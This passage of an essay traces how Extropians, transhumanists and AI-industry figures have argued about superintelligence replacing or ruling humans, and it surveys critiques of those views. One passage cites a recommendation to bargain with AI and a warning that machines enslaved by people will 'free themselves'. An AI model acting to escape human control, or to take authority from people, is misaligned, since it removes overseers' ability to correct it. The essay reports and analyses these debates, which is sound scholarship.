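Other people in the industry expect machines to take over but don't welcome it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard in October about a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. As The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, he said people hold this view because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", and don't necessarily think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a big AI lab who had resigned himself to a benevolent AI ruling over people. He said it wasn't his preferred outcome, but he was more afraid that everyone would die.

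On 25 November the argument became a public quarrel between companies. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They argue, for example, that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths. By the same reasoning, if machines also become better than people at curing diseases and preventing disasters, refusing to let them decide would be irrational, or even unethical.

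Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei:

- In February 2026 he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI.
- In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and order humans around, as professors direct graduate students.
- In an essay the same year, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people.

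He had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Executives at other companies objected to the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept one, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he mainly distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug. He wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and accused rivals of using slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to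 ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), notes that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks.

The distinction is clear for a single car or drug but much less clear for a whole society, because governing consists largely of tasks, such as setting a budget or deciding who gets a loan. If people hand these over to machines one at a time, they may end up in the scenario Bill Joy quoted from Kaczynski in 2000, with a system too complicated to take back. Amodei's idea of AI systems distributing resources also looks closer to government than to a task, though he presented it as only one possibility and thought the machines might base their judgements on human values.

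The evidence about what people at Anthropic believe is thin. Mills relied on unnamed sources, Ball works for a competitor, and nobody has published a survey. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Five days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Few Extropians would have accepted such a limit in the 1990s. Altman and Brockman also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The two aims are compatible only if AI stops well short of what is technically possible, or if people become more capable too.

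### Merging with machines

Musk hopes that people can become more capable by connecting their brains to computers. Mills reports that Musk expects superintelligence to leave humans "like pet Labradors", but backs technology that would let them keep an advantage. Altman argued in a 2017 blog post that two species wanting the same thing would come into conflict, so merging was probably the best outcome for humans. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which hopes to communicate with brain cells through ultrasound and specially designed molecules.

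Existing devices are much more modest. In January 2024 surgeons implanted a device from Musk's company Neuralink in Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed below the shoulders. It works like this:

1. A robot inserts 64 fine threads, carrying 1,024 electrodes, into the part of the brain that controls hand movements.
2. The electrodes pick up electrical pulses from nearby neurons.
3. The patient imagines moving a cursor, and software learns which pulses go with which movements.
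4. From then on, the software moves the cursor whenever it detects those pulses.

Arbaugh could play chess on a computer this way. That spring Neuralink reported that he had reached 8 bits per second, while its engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Synchron, a competitor, avoids open brain surgery by passing a mesh tube with 16 electrodes through a vein.

In 1993 Vinge hoped that 100 bits per second would help stroke victims. Arbaugh's rate was less than a tenth of that, but it was already very useful to someone who couldn't move his hands. Moravec's proposed cable between the brain's two halves was far more ambitious, because about 200 million nerve fibres connect those halves. Neuralink's first implant had about 1,000 electrodes.

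A faster connection wouldn't give people the advantage Musk wants either. Someone who consults a superintelligence through an implant gets the same advice as someone who types the question, only a few seconds sooner. The person's neurons stay as slow as before, while engineers keep improving the machine. Moravec had already concluded in 1992 that people who merged with machines would end up replacing nearly everything human in themselves.

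### Uploading becomes a matter of waiting

Moravec no longer wants to upload himself. He told a visitor that it sounded uncomfortable and a little painful, and that even in the 1990s he had never expected to live long enough to do it.

Those who still hope for uploading mostly plan to preserve something now and rely on future technology for the rest. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco describes an interest in "soft uploading", keeping detailed digital traces of a person so that a superintelligent AI might reconstruct that person. More recommends "biostasis", his preferred word for cryonics, as a "Plan A" for anyone who might die before medicine can save them.

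A well-preserved brain might still contain the connections that made up a person's memories, including memories nobody wrote down, while a collection of emails and recordings contains only what the person expressed. Many different minds could have produced the same collection. Soft uploading may therefore not even produce an accurate copy, so it faces a stronger version of the objection that Harvey Newstrom put to Hal Finney in the 1990s. It also puts superintelligence before uploading, the order Yudkowsky wanted in 1999 and den Otter feared.

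### Yudkowsky's case for enhancing people first

Yudkowsky now wants the opposite order, with human enhancement before superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for an international halt to developing superintelligence. Yudkowsky has proposed using the time to make people more intelligent, perhaps by genetic methods, so that they have a better chance of working out how to build a safe machine.

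This resembles den Otter's plan, but Yudkowsky's enhanced people would only need to be better scientists than anyone alive today, not superintelligences.

The reversal follows from his estimates. He no longer gives superintelligent machines an even chance of being benevolent, and thinks one built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If such a machine had a 1% chance of being safe, and more intelligent researchers could raise this to 20%, waiting would be the better choice unless the wait itself carried more than a 95% risk of disaster.

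A halt might not last long enough, because children with genetic enhancements would need at least twenty years to grow up and train as researchers. The available methods are also weak. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise a child's expected IQ by only about 2.5 points. More intelligent people would also be better at building dangerous machines, so the halt would have to stop them too.

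### The Extropians meet again

On 9 January 2026, Yudkowsky discussed these questions online with More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, all regulars on the old mailing list. Peter Voss, who had criticised Hall's "Ethics for Machines" in 2000, introduced the meeting. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose author sides with the transhumanists, describes a widening split between them and the "doomers".

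Yudkowsky argued that large language models are "black boxes" because nobody can inspect their workings well enough to know why they do what they do, so he expects any superintelligence built this way to cause human extinction. He now regards Friendly AI, his 2001 project, as a failure. In 2000 he argued against government control, but he has since proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would count it as a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

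More emphasised the danger of *not* building advanced AI, since everyone alive is dying of old age and AI might prevent it. Roughly 40 million people a year die of age-related causes, so if AI could otherwise have ended ageing immediately, a twenty-year halt would lead to about 800 million deaths, or about a tenth of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the halt would still be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than ten percentage points. More's argument therefore works only if the risk is small or a halt would do little to reduce it.

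More also doubts that current AI will soon lead to superintelligence or solve ageing. He told Prisco that regulation and culture usually slow the adoption of new technology. In 1998 he similarly predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". If he is right, there is less need for a halt, but fewer people would also die as a result of one. Mills, however, reports that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced insiders at the AI companies that superintelligence is imminent.

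Vita-More told the others that they were all good people who had known each other for decades, but said, "We're not aligned." The Mindplex article approves of this remark and adds that people are black boxes to one another too. But disagreement among the four is harmless because none of them could overpower the rest of humanity. People also have thousands of years of experience in guessing what others will do.

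Mindplex reports no clear position from Sandberg on the danger, though he and Yudkowsky each thought he might have invented the paperclip maximizer. Yudkowsky's opponents generally preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to a demand for perfect safety. They also suggested that people might merge with AI or use it to improve their own minds. Yudkowsky was sceptical, which is consistent with his own plan to enhance people while AI development is stopped.

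The argument also continues by email on ExI-Chat, the successor to the Extropians list. Clark's message *Human extinction outlook* (April 2026) discussed new forecasts of when the Singularity would come.

### Assumptions that people have dropped

Hardly anyone in these debates still expects a machine to be kind just because it is intelligent. Sutton, who is as enthusiastic about succession as anyone, asked Patel whether universal values even exist. Druggan describes superintelligence as a gamble. Yudkowsky gave up the assumption in the early 2000s, and Moravec's remark about neural networks suggests that training alone won't make them obedient either. Some transhumanists now hope to bargain with AI instead. The Mindplex article recommends "trade and mutual concessions" and warns that machines will find ways to free themselves if people treat them as slaves. Max More defended trade between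 unequal minds in 1999, and den Otter's objection to it still applies.

The idea of a private group racing to upload itself first has also disappeared, because nobody can upload a person. Companies with enormous computing budgets are competing to build AI instead. Den Otter, who planned such a race, feared that whoever got there first would rule everyone else, and that fear remains. Altman and Brockman defend competition partly because it "helps prevent a concentration of power", though they run one of the companies that might get there first.

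Nanotechnology is no longer the expected trigger, as it was for Yudkowsky and Bradbury in 1999, because very capable AI arrived without it. Teslo found that people in San Francisco now expect the Singularity to come from AI systems that improve themselves, perhaps within months. They still worry that a new technology will give small groups enormous destructive power, and they now have a working example in software. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes AI systems finding critical security flaws in the internet's basic infrastructure, and an urgent effort to fix them before attackers could use the same ability.

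## How historians and critics explain these views

Scholars have explained these views as religious hope, as a product of liberal politics and as a descendant of eugenics. Each explanation fits some of the posts. But people who had the same politics, read the same novels and belonged to the same mailing list often disagreed about what superintelligent machines would do, and a cause they shared can't explain that disagreement.

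### Religious hope in technical form

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks that forecasters such as Moravec and Kurzweil kept the structure of ancient prophecy but dropped God. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) compared popular books on robotics with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The last column of the table shows how well his parallels fit the debates.

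| Apocalyptic belief | Geraci's parallel | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| People are alienated in this world | The body limits learning and then dies | Good: Moravec called the body "mere jelly" |
| A heavenly world will replace it | Minds will live in cyberspace | Poor: in Moravec's 1992 talk, minds that earn too little disappear |
| The saved will receive purified bodies | People will upload themselves | Partial: Hanson's uploads work for the lowest wage they will accept |
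| God has fixed the outcome | Evolution makes intelligent machines inevitable | Good for Moravec, poor for den Otter, who wanted to change the order of inventions |

Moravec's promised replay of history, in which the dead live again, fits the religious interpretation best. Some Extropians state their religious hope openly. Prisco writes that he hasn't signed up for cryonics because he can't afford it, but that this is "no big deal" because he believes in some kind of life after death.

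Geraci has less evidence of how widely people held these beliefs. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), he reports that 30% of the robotics enthusiasts who answered his survey had read at least one of the books. He found them through websites such as robots.net, so they may not be typical, and those who had read Moravec may not have believed him. When Geraci visited Moravec's old institute at Carnegie Mellon, many people there said they had never discussed such claims.

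Geraci also treated a 2008 special report in the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum* as a sign of influence, although most of its contributors thought machines were at least centuries away from equalling the brain. Their estimate now looks far too cautious. A forecast that resembles scripture can still turn out roughly right, and Geraci doesn't claim otherwise.

Geraci's comparison with Japan is better evidence that religion affects how people think about robots. Shinto priests performed rituals when Japanese factories introduced robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the Buddha-nature within them". Geraci concludes that people can connect robots with religion without expecting an apocalypse. Still, Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, and people can want to live forever without a Christian upbringing.

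Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, use a broader definition of religion. Following the philosopher William James, they look for experiences that change a person, such as a brief, indescribable sense of contact with something greater. They judge these experiences by their effects, even if a machine or a drug produced them, and ask whether video conferencing could be an early transhumanist ritual. A definition this broad could count many absorbing hobbies as religious. It is also hard to apply to the threads on uploading and AI, where members mostly posted arguments and calculations.

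The philosopher Karl Popper's distinction between prophecy and technological prediction is more useful here. A prophecy is a forecast of something people can't prevent, while a technological prediction is a forecast of what will happen if they take certain steps. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places forecasts of the Singularity on the border between the two. Moravec was a prophet in Popper's sense when he compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a boulder. Yudkowsky moved from prophecy to technological prediction. In 1999 he thought that nobody could change the odds of a friendly superintelligence, but by 2001 he was trying to design one, a change that Geraci's parallels don't explain.

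Participants have generally preferred to trace their ideas to secular sources. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* traces the movement to rational humanism, which relies on observation and criticism instead of revelation. The secular and religious accounts are compatible, since someone can reject revelation and still hope for what it promised.

### From Marxists to free-marketeers

In *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier, who study the history of political thought, look for a political explanation. They examine three pairs of prominent transhumanists from the 1920s onwards, using their published writings, UNESCO documents and the archives of the Extropians list. They find that transhumanism began among British socialists and became mostly liberal and American after the Second World War.

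In 1929, J. D. Bernal, a Marxist crystallographer, described a future that Moravec's readers would have recognised. People would spend their first 60 to 120 years "in dancing, poetry and lovemaking", and then acquire mechanical senses and limbs. Bernal thought society had to abolish capitalism on the way, so the desire to become a machine doesn't depend on a belief in free markets.

By the 1990s the best-known transhumanists disagreed mainly about how much government they wanted. More (1991) argued in *Order Without Orderers* that transhumanists had to accept some constraint on how they pursued their goals, and he proposed spontaneous order. He distrusted even libertarian parties. Tom Bell, his co-founder, suggested that Extropians settle on the open sea, outside any country's laws.

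Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make room for other political views. A few years later he argued that markets would fail to protect humanity from extinction, because the people who could pay for that protection now might gain little from it. He wanted states to coordinate, and thought preventing humanity's destruction could justify violating a country's sovereignty.

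An earlier article, *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021), distinguishes three kinds of story about the future. It draws mainly on American writings since the 1960s about cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence. The mailing-list debates include an example of each kind.

| Kind of story | What brings the future about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Promethean | Individuals with unlimited freedom to remake themselves | Den Otter's plan to upload first |
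| Spontaneous | Markets, which combine knowledge that no planner has | Hanson's economy of copied workers |
| Scalar | Reasoning about everyone's interests over the long term | Yudkowsky's total of five trillion years of human experience |

Unlike the religious reading, this scheme explains why den Otter and Yudkowsky talked past each other about a ten-year delay. Den Otter asked what ten years were worth to the person who lived them, while Yudkowsky asked what they added to the total.

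*Silicon Valley's Bonfire of the Vainglorious*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, contrasts Bernal, who had hopes for society, with Californians who wanted to perfect themselves. This common complaint about selfishness fits den Otter fairly well, but not Yudkowsky, who said he had stopped caring about his own life.

Studies of famous thinkers can't establish what ordinary subscribers believed, especially when the list's first five years are missing from the public archive.

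### Libertarians who disagreed about AI

Distrust of government explains which remedies the Extropians considered. Den Otter wanted a private group to upload its own members, and Yudkowsky wanted one to write an AI. When Bill Joy proposed giving up dangerous research, a list member who shared many of his concerns still found the remedy authoritarian.

Their politics explains much less about what they expected machines to do. Around 2000, both More and Yudkowsky opposed government control of technology. But More expected a gradual surge spread across many businesses, while Yudkowsky hoped that a single AI, the "Sysop", would keep the peace, which is nearly the opposite of spontaneous order.

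Libertarians in these communities disagreed about how far one AI project could get ahead of the others. Competition can restrain machines only if none of them gets far ahead, so two libertarians who agree about everything else can still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Yudkowsky also changed his mind about AI years before he changed his mind about government control, which suggests that his politics didn't determine his view of AI.

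### Eugenics and the TESCREAL argument

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task, descends from eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of why AGI became such a dominant goal.

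In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres explains that TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want to re-engineer the universe and spread minds through it. The Rationalists formed around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

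Gebru and Torres base their case on the movements' own writings and on the people and organisations they have in common. Their evidence, as Globaia summarises it, includes the following:

- The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.
- In 1996, leading figures on the Extropians list ranked races by intelligence. Other members worried that the media would call transhumanists racists and "neo-eugenics".
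- In 2002 Bostrom's list of threats to humanity's future included "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people would have more children than others.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a way of scoring people that depended partly on their IQ.

Some critics describe transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals choose to improve themselves or their children and the state no longer forces them to. They also argue, on engineering grounds, that nobody can make a system safe if its uses are undefined (summarised in Jaiswal 2025, *The TESCREAL Bundle*).

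Members of the list did post racist messages. Bostrom, who wrote one of them, describes the list in *Apology for an Old Email* as unmoderated, with some interesting ideas among much that was silly or offensive. His description is a fair warning against treating any single post as the group's view, but it doesn't explain why leading members wrote racist messages. The eugenic reading also fits Moravec's description of humans as a "parasitic drag" and helps explain Weizenbaum's alarm at people who ranked living beings by their fitness.

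The eugenic assumption that more intelligent beings are better ones supports succession by machines, but it explains the fear of AI less well. By about 2002, Yudkowsky had concluded that a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still have terrible goals. This gave him less reason to treat intelligence as a measure of worth, so on this point he had moved away from the eugenic assumption, though he still wanted to enhance people.

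People have also reached the same fears by other routes. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that increasingly capable machines were bringing "the dominance of the machine" nearer. Good had raised the problem of a machine's aims in 1959. Some of today's advocates also come from outside these movements. Yoshua Bengio, whom Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) call an influential spokesperson on existential risk in *AI going rogue?*, became known for his neural-network research.

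In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan makes the most useful reply to Torres, objecting to the treatment of shared premises as a single ideology. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Brennan grants that both hold assumptions that would surprise most people, including that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Republicans and Democrats would also seem to have much in common to a medieval peasant. But many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists or Extropians.

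Torres has also called TESCREALism "a new, secular religion". Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the critics' method to their own complaints about millenarianism, the belief in a coming perfect age, and traces them to twentieth-century theology. Even if the complaints did come from there, they could still be correct. Similarly, a eugenic or Christian ancestry doesn't show whether superintelligence is possible or dangerous.

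In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius reports that Torres considers these ideas dangerous because very rich and influential people hold them. That concern doesn't depend on where the ideas came from. It matters far more now than it did in the 1990s, when list members had strong opinions about the fate of humanity but few means of acting on them.

### How AI safety became a field

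In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how a community comes to accept claims about AI as knowledge. They use "epistemic culture" to mean the shared habits through which a group produces and judges such claims. They examined career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

The Extropians already had a forum and regularly made forecasts. Hanson's 1998 debate was also an attempt at the kind of scrutiny that journals provide. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers later gained freedom by working outside universities but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

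The list offered no careers or prizes. Money came later, and Bell and Taillandier cite more than $300 million invested in AI safety since 2015. Funding helps explain why research on control lasted, but not why anyone started it when hardly anyone would pay for it. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth, so their work can't establish how unusual AI safety is. Climate researchers, for example, also make forecasts, give career advice and compete for prizes.

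In a working paper, Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, describes the emphasis on safety as a strategy that let effective altruists replace transhumanist optimism with warnings while still promoting the same technologies. That may describe some later organisations, but it can't explain where the worry came from. Den Otter was warning about hostile superintelligence in 1999, twelve years before the Centre for Effective Altruism existed.

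### Network access, cryonics and science fiction

Some of the pattern has more ordinary causes, since early access to the networks went mostly to people who worked with computers and copied programs every day. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, identifies the movement's core belief as being that a mind is fundamentally information. Programmers would find that easier to accept than most people, and Hanson explicitly compared uploading a brain to moving software to another machine. But Harvey Newstrom, who used the same list, insisted that a copy of him would be somebody else.

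Access also affected which worries people expressed, since few subscribers expected to lose their own jobs.

Each venue's rules probably mattered more than its members' backgrounds. AIList contributors had grants and reputations to protect, while the Extropians could at first speculate in private.

Cryonics gave some Extropians a personal interest in the distant future. A frozen person can be revived only if someone develops very advanced medicine and wants to use it on them. Max More had promoted cryonics since the 1980s. Bell and Taillandier credit the Extropians with bringing cryonics supporters together with space and nanotechnology enthusiasts.

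If cryonics explained their views of AI, though, its supporters should have been patient, because frozen people can wait for a safe machine. They also had good reason to care what a superintelligence would want, since it might decide whether to revive them. More's hope of ending ageing is instead a reason for haste, because people who haven't been frozen will die while they wait. An interest in living longer can therefore support either caution or haste, depending on how much someone trusts cryonics.

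Science fiction supplied many of the ideas. Vinge wrote novels, members of the list used Asimov's laws to discuss control, and many of the graduate students Geraci met at Carnegie Mellon knew of uploading from stories. The theologian William Grassie, whom CTNS quotes, calls the Singularity movement "science fiction as social movement".

Not all of Usenet's science-fiction readers became Extropians, and no public reply to Moravec's talk survives from alt.cyberpunk. The stories also differ in the futures they recommend. Geraci notes that novelists such as Charles Stross look for ways superintelligence and uploading could go wrong, because a plot needs trouble. The same book could therefore give readers both hopes and fears about these technologies.

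### Arguments without machines to test them

The weakness of AI in the 1990s explains the style of these debates better than religion or politics does. Nobody could examine a self-improving machine, so people argued by analogy with butterflies, oil companies and extinct marsupials. Each analogy supported a different conclusion, and no experiment could rule any of them out.

Better machines have brought people closer to agreement on some points, such as the role of nanotechnology. But Yudkowsky and More, who can both use today's AI, disagree more sharply than they did in 1998. This suggests that a lack of evidence wasn't the only problem, though neither can learn from current systems how a superintelligence would behave.
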